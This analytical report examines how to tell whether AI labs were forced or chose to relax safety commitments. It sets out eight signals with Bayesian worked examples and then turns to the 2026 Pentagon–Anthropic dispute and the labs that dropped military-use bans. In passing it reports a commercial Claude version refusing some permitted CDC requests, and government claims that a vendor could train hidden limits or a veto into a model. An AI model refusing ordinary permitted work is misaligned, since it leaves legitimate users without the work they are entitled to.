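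Blaming the IMF seems to give leaders little protection from the public. *Is the IMF a Scapegoat?* (Abouharb, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,946 Kenyans read invented news articles about economic reforms. Those whose article blamed the IMF supported President William Ruto slightly more than those who read a neutral version, by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation. When the article added that the opposition blamed Ruto, the gain roughly halved and was no longer statistically significant. Readers held the IMF more responsible without holding Ruto less responsible, though fewer picked him when they had to name one culprit. *The Scapegoating Hypothesis Revisited* (Abouharb, Reinsberg and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2026) tested two ways of deflecting blame onto the IMF in a survey experiment in Pakistan, and both failed.

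Lacalle's strategy, however, worked by giving people who could block him more to lose by opposing him, so it did not depend on the public forgiving him. Similarly, if safety staff object to lifting a ban, a lab's chief executive could sign a contract that requires the lab to lift it. The staff would then have to argue for breaking a contract, and the executive could truthfully say that the lab was obligated to lift the ban. To judge that claim, an outsider needs to know who invited the obligation.

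### Eight signals

These cases suggest eight things to look for when a lab relaxes a commitment.

| Signal | Suggests the pressure caused the change | Suggests the lab wanted it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Source and instrument | A named party made a specific threat | The lab cites only a general climate |
| Order of events | The threat came before any plan to change | Plans or similar changes came first |
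| Fit | The lab gave up only what the other side demanded | The lab went well beyond the demand |
| Resistance | The lab fought, or offered something narrower | It gave way without trying alternatives |
| Comparators | Only labs under the same pressure changed | Labs free of the pressure changed too |
| Consistency | The reasons match across time and audiences | The reasons shift or conflict |
| Openness | The lab announced and explained the change | It changed the text silently |
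| Restoration | The promise returned after the pressure ended | The lab kept the looser rule |

None of them is decisive, and a lab could fake or misreport most of them.

### Who applied the pressure, and when

Outsiders can check a threat that comes from a named official, with a date and a stated penalty. The best evidence is a document from the party that made the threat, such as a letter, a contract clause or a regulator's public order. A lab that cites "geopolitics" or "the competitive landscape" gives them nothing to verify. But the absence of a documented threat is weaker evidence of a chosen reversal than a documented threat is of a forced one, because governments can make threats in private and forbid the recipient to disclose them. A lab may also keep quiet for fear of making things worse.

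A documented demand can mislead too, if the recipient asked for it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US commerce secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department had requested it by letter. The record showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for an agency to request it. The Supreme Court found that the stated reason appeared contrived. Outsiders should therefore check the correspondence that came before a demand as well as the demand itself.

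The order of events is often the easiest signal to establish. If a lab was advertising for military sales staff or drafting a new policy before anyone threatened it, it probably already wanted to change. Employment law treats timing similarly. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court held that if an employer was already considering a transfer before an employee sued, going ahead with it afterward is not evidence of retaliation.

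Timing is easy to misread, though. Public threats usually follow private ones, so a policy change that comes before a public threat may still be a response to a private one. A lab may also give in before it is threatened, because it has seen what happened to another company. Conversely, a lab that wants an excuse can delay a planned change until a suitable threat arrives. Dated internal drafts are therefore better evidence than the dates of press releases.

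### What the lab gave up, and what it tried first

If pressure fully explains a reversal, the change should roughly match what the other side demanded. Uruguay's government went further in 1990, reaching a budget surplus when the announced program allowed a deficit. If a lab faces a demand to let one agency use its models for one purpose and responds by deleting its restrictions for every customer, the demand alone cannot explain the change.

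Even with a close match, a lab may have some choice in how it complies. The University of Glasgow's *IMF must work harder to avoid payments being used* (2022) describes research by Bernhard Reinsberg and a colleague on how people experience IMF programs. In Africa, Asia and Latin America, government supporters viewed the consequences more favorably than opposition supporters. That fits a long-standing argument that governments carry out these programs selectively for political ends. The surveys do not prove favoritism, because supporters may judge their own side's policies more kindly. A lab under real pressure could likewise choose to give up the safeguards it finds most burdensome.

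A lab that goes beyond a demand does not always want to change. A frightened lab may offer more than the other side wants in the hope of ending the dispute, and engineers may find one general rule simpler than an exception for one customer. If the demand is vague, no one can tell whether the lab exceeded it. And a lab that helps write the demand can make sure its change matches the demand exactly.

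Resistance is more informative because a lab can lose something by resisting. CSET, a research center on technology and security at Georgetown University, has applied the idea of costly signals to AI. These are statements or actions that expose the sender to political, reputational or financial losses if it backs down. A lab that sues a major customer, or loses a contract while negotiating, has given up something that a lab secretly pleased by the demand would normally keep. For the same reason, Tanzania's years without IMF money are convincing evidence that its government disliked the conditions. A statement of regret deserves little weight because a lab gives up almost nothing by making it.

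A lab that was forced should also have sought a smaller concession, such as an exception for a single agency, a time limit, or extra monitoring in place of a ban, and it should have records of those offers. But a small lab might give in at once because it cannot afford a lawsuit, and a lab that refuses may only be holding out for a better price. Tanzania walked away from IMF talks in 1979 and returned the next year to much softer terms. It therefore matters whether the lab was negotiating over the safeguard or the money.

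### What other labs did

Comparing labs can help show whether a reversal was forced. If another lab kept its promise under the same threat, at least some labs could survive the threat. If a lab made the same change without being threatened, something other than a threat can cause that change. In *Murthy*, one of the doctors who sued complained of restrictions on LinkedIn, but the record contained no evidence that the White House had ever communicated with LinkedIn.

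Comparing a company with its rivals can also test its claim that a commitment was impractical. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%. As they point out, one company's commitment to a measure is evidence against another's claim that the measure is impractical or premature. However, they scored only written commitments, and a rival's record of keeping a commitment is stronger evidence that it is practical than the commitment alone.

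No two labs are in quite the same position. One may depend on a single government customer while another has a rich parent company. Their choices also affect each other. Once the first lab gives in, the government may have what it needs and stop pressing the second, which then looks more resolute than it was. The comparison is most persuasive when the labs are similar in size, have similar customers, and received the same demand at about the same time.

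### What the lab said about it

A lab that was forced to reverse a commitment should be able to give the same main explanation to customers, staff, investors and courts. If it tells the public that a government left it no choice but tells investors that the change opens an attractive market, at least one audience has received an incomplete account. Statements that carry a penalty for lying, such as court testimony and securities filings, deserve more weight than blog posts.

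Additional reasons for a decision may be compatible with the first one, because several people may have supported the decision for different reasons and each may describe their own honestly. Lawyers may also stop a lab from mentioning a threat until a lawsuit is over. A consistent explanation can still be false, since a company with a good communications department can repeat a false reason for years without changing it.

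A lab forced to drop a commitment also has a reason to say so publicly, since publicity may bring it allies and protect its reputation. A lab that silently deletes a promise, as OpenAI did with its military ban in 2024, gives up both benefits. Outsiders should also check whether the lab followed its normal procedure, including any required board vote or consultation. Stelling and colleagues note that without change logs, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening.

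A lab's openness about a change is better evidence of its willingness to answer for the change than of the cause. A lab may hide a forced concession out of embarrassment or because of a legal order, while a lab that chose to relax a commitment can be open about it if a ready excuse makes the announcement easy.

### What happened after the pressure ended

If a lab gave up a promise only because of a threat, it has a reason to restore the promise when the threat ends. Platforms in *Murthy* kept enforcing their rules on COVID-19 misinformation after officials had largely stopped contacting them, which fits the majority's view that the platforms had their own reasons for those rules. Similarly, after the 1990 agreement ran out, Lacalle signed another in 1992 and then left nearly 70% of the loan undrawn.

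This signal arrives late, sometimes years after the decision. By then customers may depend on the new rule, staff who supported the old one may have left, and a new government could easily renew the threat. A lab may therefore keep a change that it made against its will. It may also restore a promise for reasons unrelated to the pressure, such as a public outcry. The lab can make the evidence clearer by stating, when it makes the change, what event would lead it to restore the old promise. Such a statement is easy to make, but once that event happens, outsiders can check whether the lab meant it.

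### Why profit is weak evidence

Labs nearly always benefit commercially from dropping a safety commitment, whether they were forced to or chose to, so the profit critics often point out is weak evidence of choice. Safety commitments restrict what a lab can sell or how fast it can release a model, so relaxing one tends to help the business. A lab that gives in to an economic threat to keep a large contract also ends up better off commercially than if it had lost the contract, even if it hated the terms.

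Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of chosen relaxations bring some commercial benefit and 85% of forced ones do. Finding a benefit then multiplies the odds that the lab chose the change, rather than being forced into it, by only about 1.1. Specific commercial evidence is more useful. A lab that prepared a product for the forbidden market before anyone threatened it, or that sought far more business than the threatening party had demanded, has shown that it had its own plan. Evidence that the lab lost money by making the change would also be informative, since the lab would then need another reason for wanting it.

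### A worked example in odds

Bayesian reasoning can combine signals that point in different directions. It starts with the odds of one explanation over another before considering the evidence. Each piece of evidence then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how likely the evidence is under the first explanation divided by how likely it is under the second. A ratio above 1 favors the first explanation, and a ratio below 1 favors the second.

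We can compare two explanations for why the earlier lab lifted its ban on police use and also opened its models to private security firms. The first is that it was forced, and would have kept its old rules without the threat. The second is that it chose the whole change, and would have made it at about the same time anyway. We assume starting odds of 1 to 2 that it was forced, or a 33% chance. This figure and those below are invented.

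| Evidence | Probability if forced | Probability if chosen | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A documented threat came first | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| The lab sued before giving way | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| It also admitted private security firms | 15% | 45% | 1/3 |
| A similar lab under the same threat kept its ban | 30% | 60% | 1/2 |

The four ratios multiply to 2, which raises the odds that the lab was forced from 1:2 to 1:1, or a 50% chance. Someone who started at even odds would end at 67%, and someone who started at 1:5 would end at 29%. They would still disagree after seeing the same evidence, but writing out the figures at least lets readers see whether a dispute is about the evidence or about how much anyone trusted the lab beforehand.

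Multiplying the ratios works only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose the lab's announcement blamed the government, its chief executive repeated this in an interview, and a newspaper attributed the same explanation to company officials. All three reports come from the company, and once it had published its explanation, the executive and the officials would probably have repeated it whether or not it was true. If the announcement has a ratio of 2 and each repetition only 1.05, the even odds rise to about 2.2 to 1, or a 69% chance that the lab was forced. An analyst who gave each report a ratio of 2 would multiply the odds by 8 and get 89%.

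The eight signals can overlap in the same way. One leaked letter might identify the source of a threat, establish its date and show that its terms matched the new policy. If the lab turned out to have solicited the letter, all three signals would weaken. To avoid counting the same fact repeatedly, an analyst can group evidence by where it came from. The analyst should then ask how much more likely each new item would be if the reversal were forced than if it were chosen, given what is already known.

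### When motives are mixed

The calculation above treated the whole change as either forced or chosen, but part of it may have been forced and part chosen. Perhaps without the threat the lab would have kept the police ban, but it was already planning to admit private security firms. In that case, each part of the change needs a separate estimate of the odds.

The decision to admit security firms is less relevant to why the lab dropped its ban on police use. It still suggests that the lab liked looser rules, so its ratio might be 2/3 instead of 1/3. With the other figures unchanged, the odds that the threat caused the lab to let the police in become 2 to 1, or 67%. The threat does little to explain why the lab admitted security firms, which the government never requested. The lab could fairly cite pressure for letting the police in, but it would owe the public a separate explanation for the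 security firms.

Sometimes two causes are each strong enough to produce the same change. A lab might have planned to drop a promise for commercial reasons in the same week that a government issued a threat the lab could not have resisted. The lab would have dropped the promise anyway, so the threat made no difference to the outcome, but it would be wrong to conclude that the threat was harmless or that the lab could have held out against it.

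Since 1991, American law has allowed employees to establish discrimination by showing that race, sex or another protected trait was one motivating factor in a decision, even if the employer had other motives. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, it has still broken the law but owes no damages. Outsiders can draw a similar distinction for labs. A government that made an improper threat deserves criticism even if the lab had other reasons to change, but a lab that would have made the same change anyway cannot use the threat as an excuse.

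## What happened when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic?

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, threatened to punish Anthropic unless it dropped two limits on military use of Claude, its family of AI models. Anthropic refused, and the department carried out part of its threat. The company then sued, and private emails, an internal memo and an account of the key meeting became public through the lawsuits. Outsiders therefore know far more about this episode than about any other case of government pressure on an AI lab.

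### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

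Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike without human approval. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

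In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department began discussing a new use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy in a memo requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Existing contracts had to include the clause within 180 days, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. Under this policy, suppliers cannot restrict the military's use of a model beyond what the law requires.

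Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

### The ultimatum of 24 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, was there, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He did not say Claude was insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the clause.

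If Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Or the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) described both threats the same day, citing people familiar with the meeting.

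### What the two threats could legally do

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Its best-established power is to make companies fill government orders first. Rozenshtein explains that the government has rarely used the act's broader power, to make companies accept contracts and to allocate their goods and services, since the 1950s.

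Whether the broader power covered Hegseth's demand depended on whether he was asking for an existing product. The government could argue that Claude without contractual limits was the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of its service and that it didn't sell Claude without them to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the law's sweeping language somewhat favored the government on this question. An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks more like a new product and the order might compel speech. But Rozenshtein pointed out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behavior.

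Two separate laws let the department exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk, and Hegseth eventually used both.

| | Section 3252, enacted in 2010 | Section 4713, enacted in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
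| What the department can do | Exclude the supplier from sensitive national security systems | Bar contracts with the supplier and subcontracts that use it for the department's work |
| Required finding | Less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Warning to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required, but an urgent security need can delay it |
| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | A federal trial court in California | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |

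Neither law lets the secretary bar military contractors from all business with a company. Duffy notes in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the government had never publicly designated a company under the older law. It had publicly used the newer one only once, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties, and only for intelligence contracts.

Rozenshtein and Lin both found the two threats hard to reconcile. The Defense Production Act threat implied that the military needed Claude badly enough to seize it on the military's own terms, while the supply-chain threat implied that Claude was too dangerous to use. A defender of the Pentagon could answer that the danger was Anthropic's restrictions, so the military wanted Claude without them or not at all. That answer fails if the Pentagon feared sabotage, because compelling a company to work gives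 it more reason to sabotage its product. The threats made more sense as bargaining, since each put pressure on Anthropic to agree.

### Refusal, punishment and two rulings

On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. The Pentagon itself could keep using Claude for up to six months. Duffy reports that the US began bombing Iran hours later with the help of Anthropic's tools.

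Hegseth formalized the designations on 3 March, relying on a memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. In the memo, Michael called the company "hostile" and an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March, he sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin blocked the government actions challenged in her case while it continued. On 8 April, the appeals court declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war.

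On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticizing it in public, had given it no fair chance to respond, and had misused Section 3252. She reasoned that Congress wrote that law to stop covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. She also concluded that the official reasons appeared pretextual. Michael had written his memo one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation, although department rules assigned the risk assessment to a different official. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures.

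The appeals court reached the opposite result on the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 25 September, two of three D.C. Circuit judges held that Section 4713 covered Anthropic's control over Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held a supplier can pose a risk under this law without any bad motive, and had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. It also reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive acts, not "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes.

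On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

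The two courts differ over why the government punished Anthropic. Lin found that the government would not have done so if the company had kept its objections private. The D.C. Circuit attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term". That finding defeated Anthropic's free speech claim, but it ties the punishment more directly to the safety commitment. A lab that refused the clause quietly might have lost only a contract on Lin's account, but on the D.C. Circuit's, the refusal alone could be enough to trigger the designation.

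### The government's case

The department argued that it could not rely in combat on a model whose maker decides what the model will refuse to do. Michael's memo described AI models as black boxes that a supplier could alter without the military noticing, and said that Anthropic's terms gave it an "operational veto". The government pointed to three episodes:

- According to Michael, Anthropic said in December 2025 that the department would have to call it in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.
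- In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.
- An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. News reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

Anthropic answered that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and that the department tested each new version before using it. The company had worked with the health agency to fix the refusals, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

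In the California case, the government stopped arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation and argued instead that the company could train hidden limits into a future version. The D.C. Circuit found a similar concern persuasive. It reasoned that the military will need new versions and cannot use models that "remain trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each version's behavior through training. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

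This is a good reason for a military to avoid depending on a supplier it distrusts, but it does not fully explain the ultimatum, because Anthropic could still have shaped the next model after signing the clause. Lin made this point and added that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The best reply is that Anthropic's refusal made its ability to shape the model matter more, because it showed that the company might put its own judgment ahead of its customer's. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the Pentagon on similar grounds, writing that Lin had underrated the uncertainty created by a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses".

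But even if that reply is right, it supports only removing Claude from military systems, and Anthropic had offered to help with that removal. It does not explain why agencies with no military role had to stop using Claude, or why a defense contractor should stop using it in civilian work.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. The government offered no evidence against these figures, but they are a litigant's forecast of what would happen without court protection.

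The damage Lin could document was smaller. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, the Pentagon canceled its own contracts with Anthropic, but the government argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended.

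The legal restrictions on contractors were also narrower than Hegseth's announcement suggested. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers said in court that the Section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers. Even so, after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

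Anthropic also did well in some respects after refusing. The government cited reports of the company's growing revenue in April and June, and its rising valuation. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting Anthropic. It is also unclear how much of the growth came from sympathetic customers rather than better models. In April, White House officials were still discussing working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

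When Anthropic refused on 26 February, it could not have known that a judge would block most of the penalties a month later. What it risked that day is therefore better evidence of its motives than the outcome, which a skeptic could take as a sign that the refusal was good marketing.

### Was it coercion?

The threat came from an identifiable official who wanted Anthropic to drop a safety commitment. It is less clear whether he threatened to leave the company worse off than it was entitled to be. Anthropic had no right to the Pentagon's business, and if the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the department could also lawfully exclude the company from its supply chain. That part of the threat might then count as a tough condition set by a customer rather than coercion.

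Hegseth also threatened to cut Anthropic off from anyone affiliated with the department. The ban he later announced covered business unrelated to the military, and the government conceded in court that no statute authorized it. Anthropic was entitled to sell Claude to willing private companies, so this part of the threat was wrongful regardless of how the appeal ends. Hegseth was blocking Anthropic's alternatives, like the employer on Zimmerman's island. Because Anthropic held out, most philosophers would call the episode attempted coercion.

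The eight signals apply to changes in a commitment. Anthropic kept its two limits but agreed during the negotiations to drop most of its other restrictions, so the signals can help explain that concession as well as its refusal to give up the two limits.

| Signal | Evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Source and instrument | Hegseth named two legal instruments and a deadline | A real threat, with little room for doubt |
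| Order of events | The demand came in fall 2025 and the recorded ultimatum in February | The ultimatum cannot explain concessions made before it |
| Fit | Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept two | It conceded less than the Pentagon demanded |
| Resistance | It offered a handover to another supplier, refused, then sued | It strongly opposed dropping the last two |
| Comparators | Other labs reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms | Not every lab shared Anthropic's objections, or its willingness to act on them |
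| Consistency | Its emails and public statements gave similar reasons | The stated reasons for refusing were probably sincere |
| Openness | Amodei announced the refusal before the deadline | Anthropic was ready to answer for it publicly |
| Restoration | It never removed the two limits | No evidence either way |

On this evidence, Anthropic dropped the other restrictions to keep a valued customer, which is ordinary bargaining. An earlier private threat would change that assessment. A senior defense official told Axios more than a week before the deadline that the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price", but that remark also came months after the demand.

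### What the case reveals about labs that comply

Heck's account, the emails and Michael's memo became public because Anthropic sued. If the company had signed on 27 February, outsiders would have had little more than anonymous reports of a tense meeting. A lab that gives in has no lawsuit that would make such evidence public, and it would rather not embarrass its customer.

Anthropic's resistance shows that one lab with large revenues from other customers and the money to fight in two courts could hold out. A smaller lab might not have lasted until a judge could help. The case does not show that the labs that accepted the clause did so against their will. Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and if that was true, some of them may have had no objection to the clause.

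The punishment may also have put pressure on every lab that negotiated afterward. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. To judge whether a lab that signed later was forced to, outsiders would need evidence of what it was willing to accept before 27 February, such as earlier drafts of its contract.

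### The weaker scaling policy published the same day

On the day of the meeting, Anthropic also released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which weakened its promise to pause. *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic* (Angelo, 2026) reported the two events together, and readers could easily assume that one caused the other.

The ultimatum probably did not cause the new scaling policy. The board must approve changes to the policy, so Anthropic had almost certainly written the text before Hegseth set his deadline. The change also does not match the Pentagon's demand, which was for freedom to use Claude as it liked. The scaling policy governs when Anthropic trains and releases models. Lin's detailed account of the negotiations mentions no request to change the policy. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained the new policy by pointing to competitors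 that were "blazing ahead".

The months of pressure before the meeting could still have had some influence. The dispute was already in the news, and Anthropic complained in its announcement of a political climate that favored competitiveness over safety. The company might also have picked a busy week to draw less attention to the change. The shared date doesn't show whether either happened, particularly since almost any release that winter would have fallen close to some part of the months-long dispute.

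The coincidence shows that a lab can defend one commitment at great risk while loosening another. Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted models is therefore poor evidence that it changed the scaling policy reluctantly, and the new policy is no better as evidence that the refusal was insincere.

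## Which AI labs lifted their bans on military use, and were they forced to?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google loosened their rules on military use between January 2024 and February 2025. No public evidence shows that a government threatened any of them into doing so. In 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted the "any lawful use" clause that Anthropic refused. It is harder to tell whether these three were coerced, because the Pentagon insisted on the clause and punished Anthropic for rejecting it. But all three had accepted the same clause for unclassified work before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum.

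### Project Maven and Google's 2018 pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, partly to help choose targets. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking Pichai to cancel the company's part in it, and dozens resigned the following month, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published its AI principles. They included a list of four kinds of technology that Google would not design or deploy:

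- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons and other technologies mainly meant "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

The ban always allowed some military work. In the same post, Google promised to keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

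Part of Google had wanted to do more military work. William Fitzgerald, a former member of its policy team, recalled that the US deputy defense secretary visited the headquarters of Google's cloud business in 2017. Staff there were already building infrastructure for top-secret Pentagon projects, according to Business Standard. Employee pressure against those plans led to the pledge.

Employees had less power by the time Google dropped the pledge. After Maven, the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, according to a former employee who resigned over the project and spoke to Nolan for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Layoffs had also made staff easier to ignore. In 2024 Google fired more than two dozen people who protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, according to Transformer's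 *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. So Google may have dropped the pledge partly because its staff could no longer stop it, an explanation that requires no new outside pressure.

### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

OpenAI's old usage policy listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate examples of activity with a high risk of physical harm. The January 2024 version prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. A military customer using OpenAI's services for logistics or intelligence would have broken the old rule, but not clearly the new one.

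OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. He would not say whether the new rule against harm banned all military use, as the old wording clearly had. He later added by email that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The second explanation is more believable, and it suggests that OpenAI changed its policy voluntarily.

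The Pentagon was interested in commercial AI models but was not demanding them. In November 2023 the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, said that most commercial systems "aren't yet technically mature enough" to meet the department's ethical principles. An official with those doubts had little reason to threaten a supplier. OpenAI won a $200 million contract in June 2025, 17 months after it deleted its ban on military use. Dawn reported that the contract covered prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". Given the gap, this contract is unlikely to have prompted the change, though OpenAI could hardly have accepted it under the old rule.

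### Anthropic and Meta make exceptions for governments

Anthropic took a narrower approach, announcing in June 2024 that selected government agencies could use Claude under contractual exceptions to its usage policy. The exceptions covered legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to uncover covert influence campaigns or give early warning of military activity. Anthropic kept its bans on designing or using weapons, on disinformation and on malicious cyber operations. According to Tom's Hardware, it then became the first lab to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, through the data company Palantir.

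By the time Judge Lin described Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon in 2026, the exceptions had grown to include offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had therefore been loosening its rules for a government customer well before Hegseth threatened it, and no known threat explains those earlier steps.

Meta's Llama models are free to download, and their terms banned military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. It argued that democracies would benefit if American open models succeeded over Chinese ones. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older Llama model. The report embarrassed Meta but did not amount to a threat. It also showed that Meta had no practical way to stop people from breaking the ban once they had downloaded the model.

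### Google removes its list

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its principles with a shorter set. Bloomberg compared the new page with screenshots of the old one and reported that the section on applications Google would not pursue had disappeared, according to The Boston Globe. Google's blog post about the new principles, published the same day, did not mention the deleted promises.

Google deleted less than it appeared to. In *Responsible AI*, the post that accompanied the change, it still committed to respecting widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to checking whether benefits substantially outweighed risks. Those commitments resemble the first and fourth entries on the 2018 list. Google dropped the other two entries, the flat bans on weapons and surveillance, which were also the easiest for an outsider to verify.

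In its post, Google justified the change by saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and international bodies had published their own principles, and that there was a global competition for leadership that democracies ought to win. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and co-wrote the post, said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that Google's values had not changed, but that capable models were now widely available and Western democratic values were under threat. He added that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely able to, such as by improving defenses against cyber and biological attacks.

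That example does not explain the change. Google had expressly said in 2018 that it would continue cybersecurity work for the military, and the old list did not prevent it from defending people against biological attacks. The other reasons might justify some work on weapons, but Hassabis also told Axios that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons. A company with that view could have replaced the flat ban with a narrower one.

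Hassabis had personal reasons to dislike the change. When he joined Google, he got the company to pledge never to use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes, according to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. In 2018 he also joined more than 2,400 people in AI in pledging not to work on autonomous weapons. His support for the new principles could mean that he had changed his mind, or that Google had more leverage over him than it once did, but the decision was Google's in either case.

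Fortune noted that Google changed its principles about two weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The company may have hoped to please the new administration, or expected less criticism under it. But nobody has shown that the administration demanded that Google drop its list.

### Did anyone force the changes of 2024 and 2025?

| Signal | OpenAI, Jan 2024 | Anthropic, Jun 2024 | Meta, Nov 2024 | Google, Feb 2025 |
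|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and instrument | Pentagon interest; no known threat | No known threat | No known threat | General climate; no named party |
| Order of events | Planned work with DARPA | Exceptions came before the Palantir partnership | Followed news of Chinese military use | Cloud unit prepared for secret work in 2017 |
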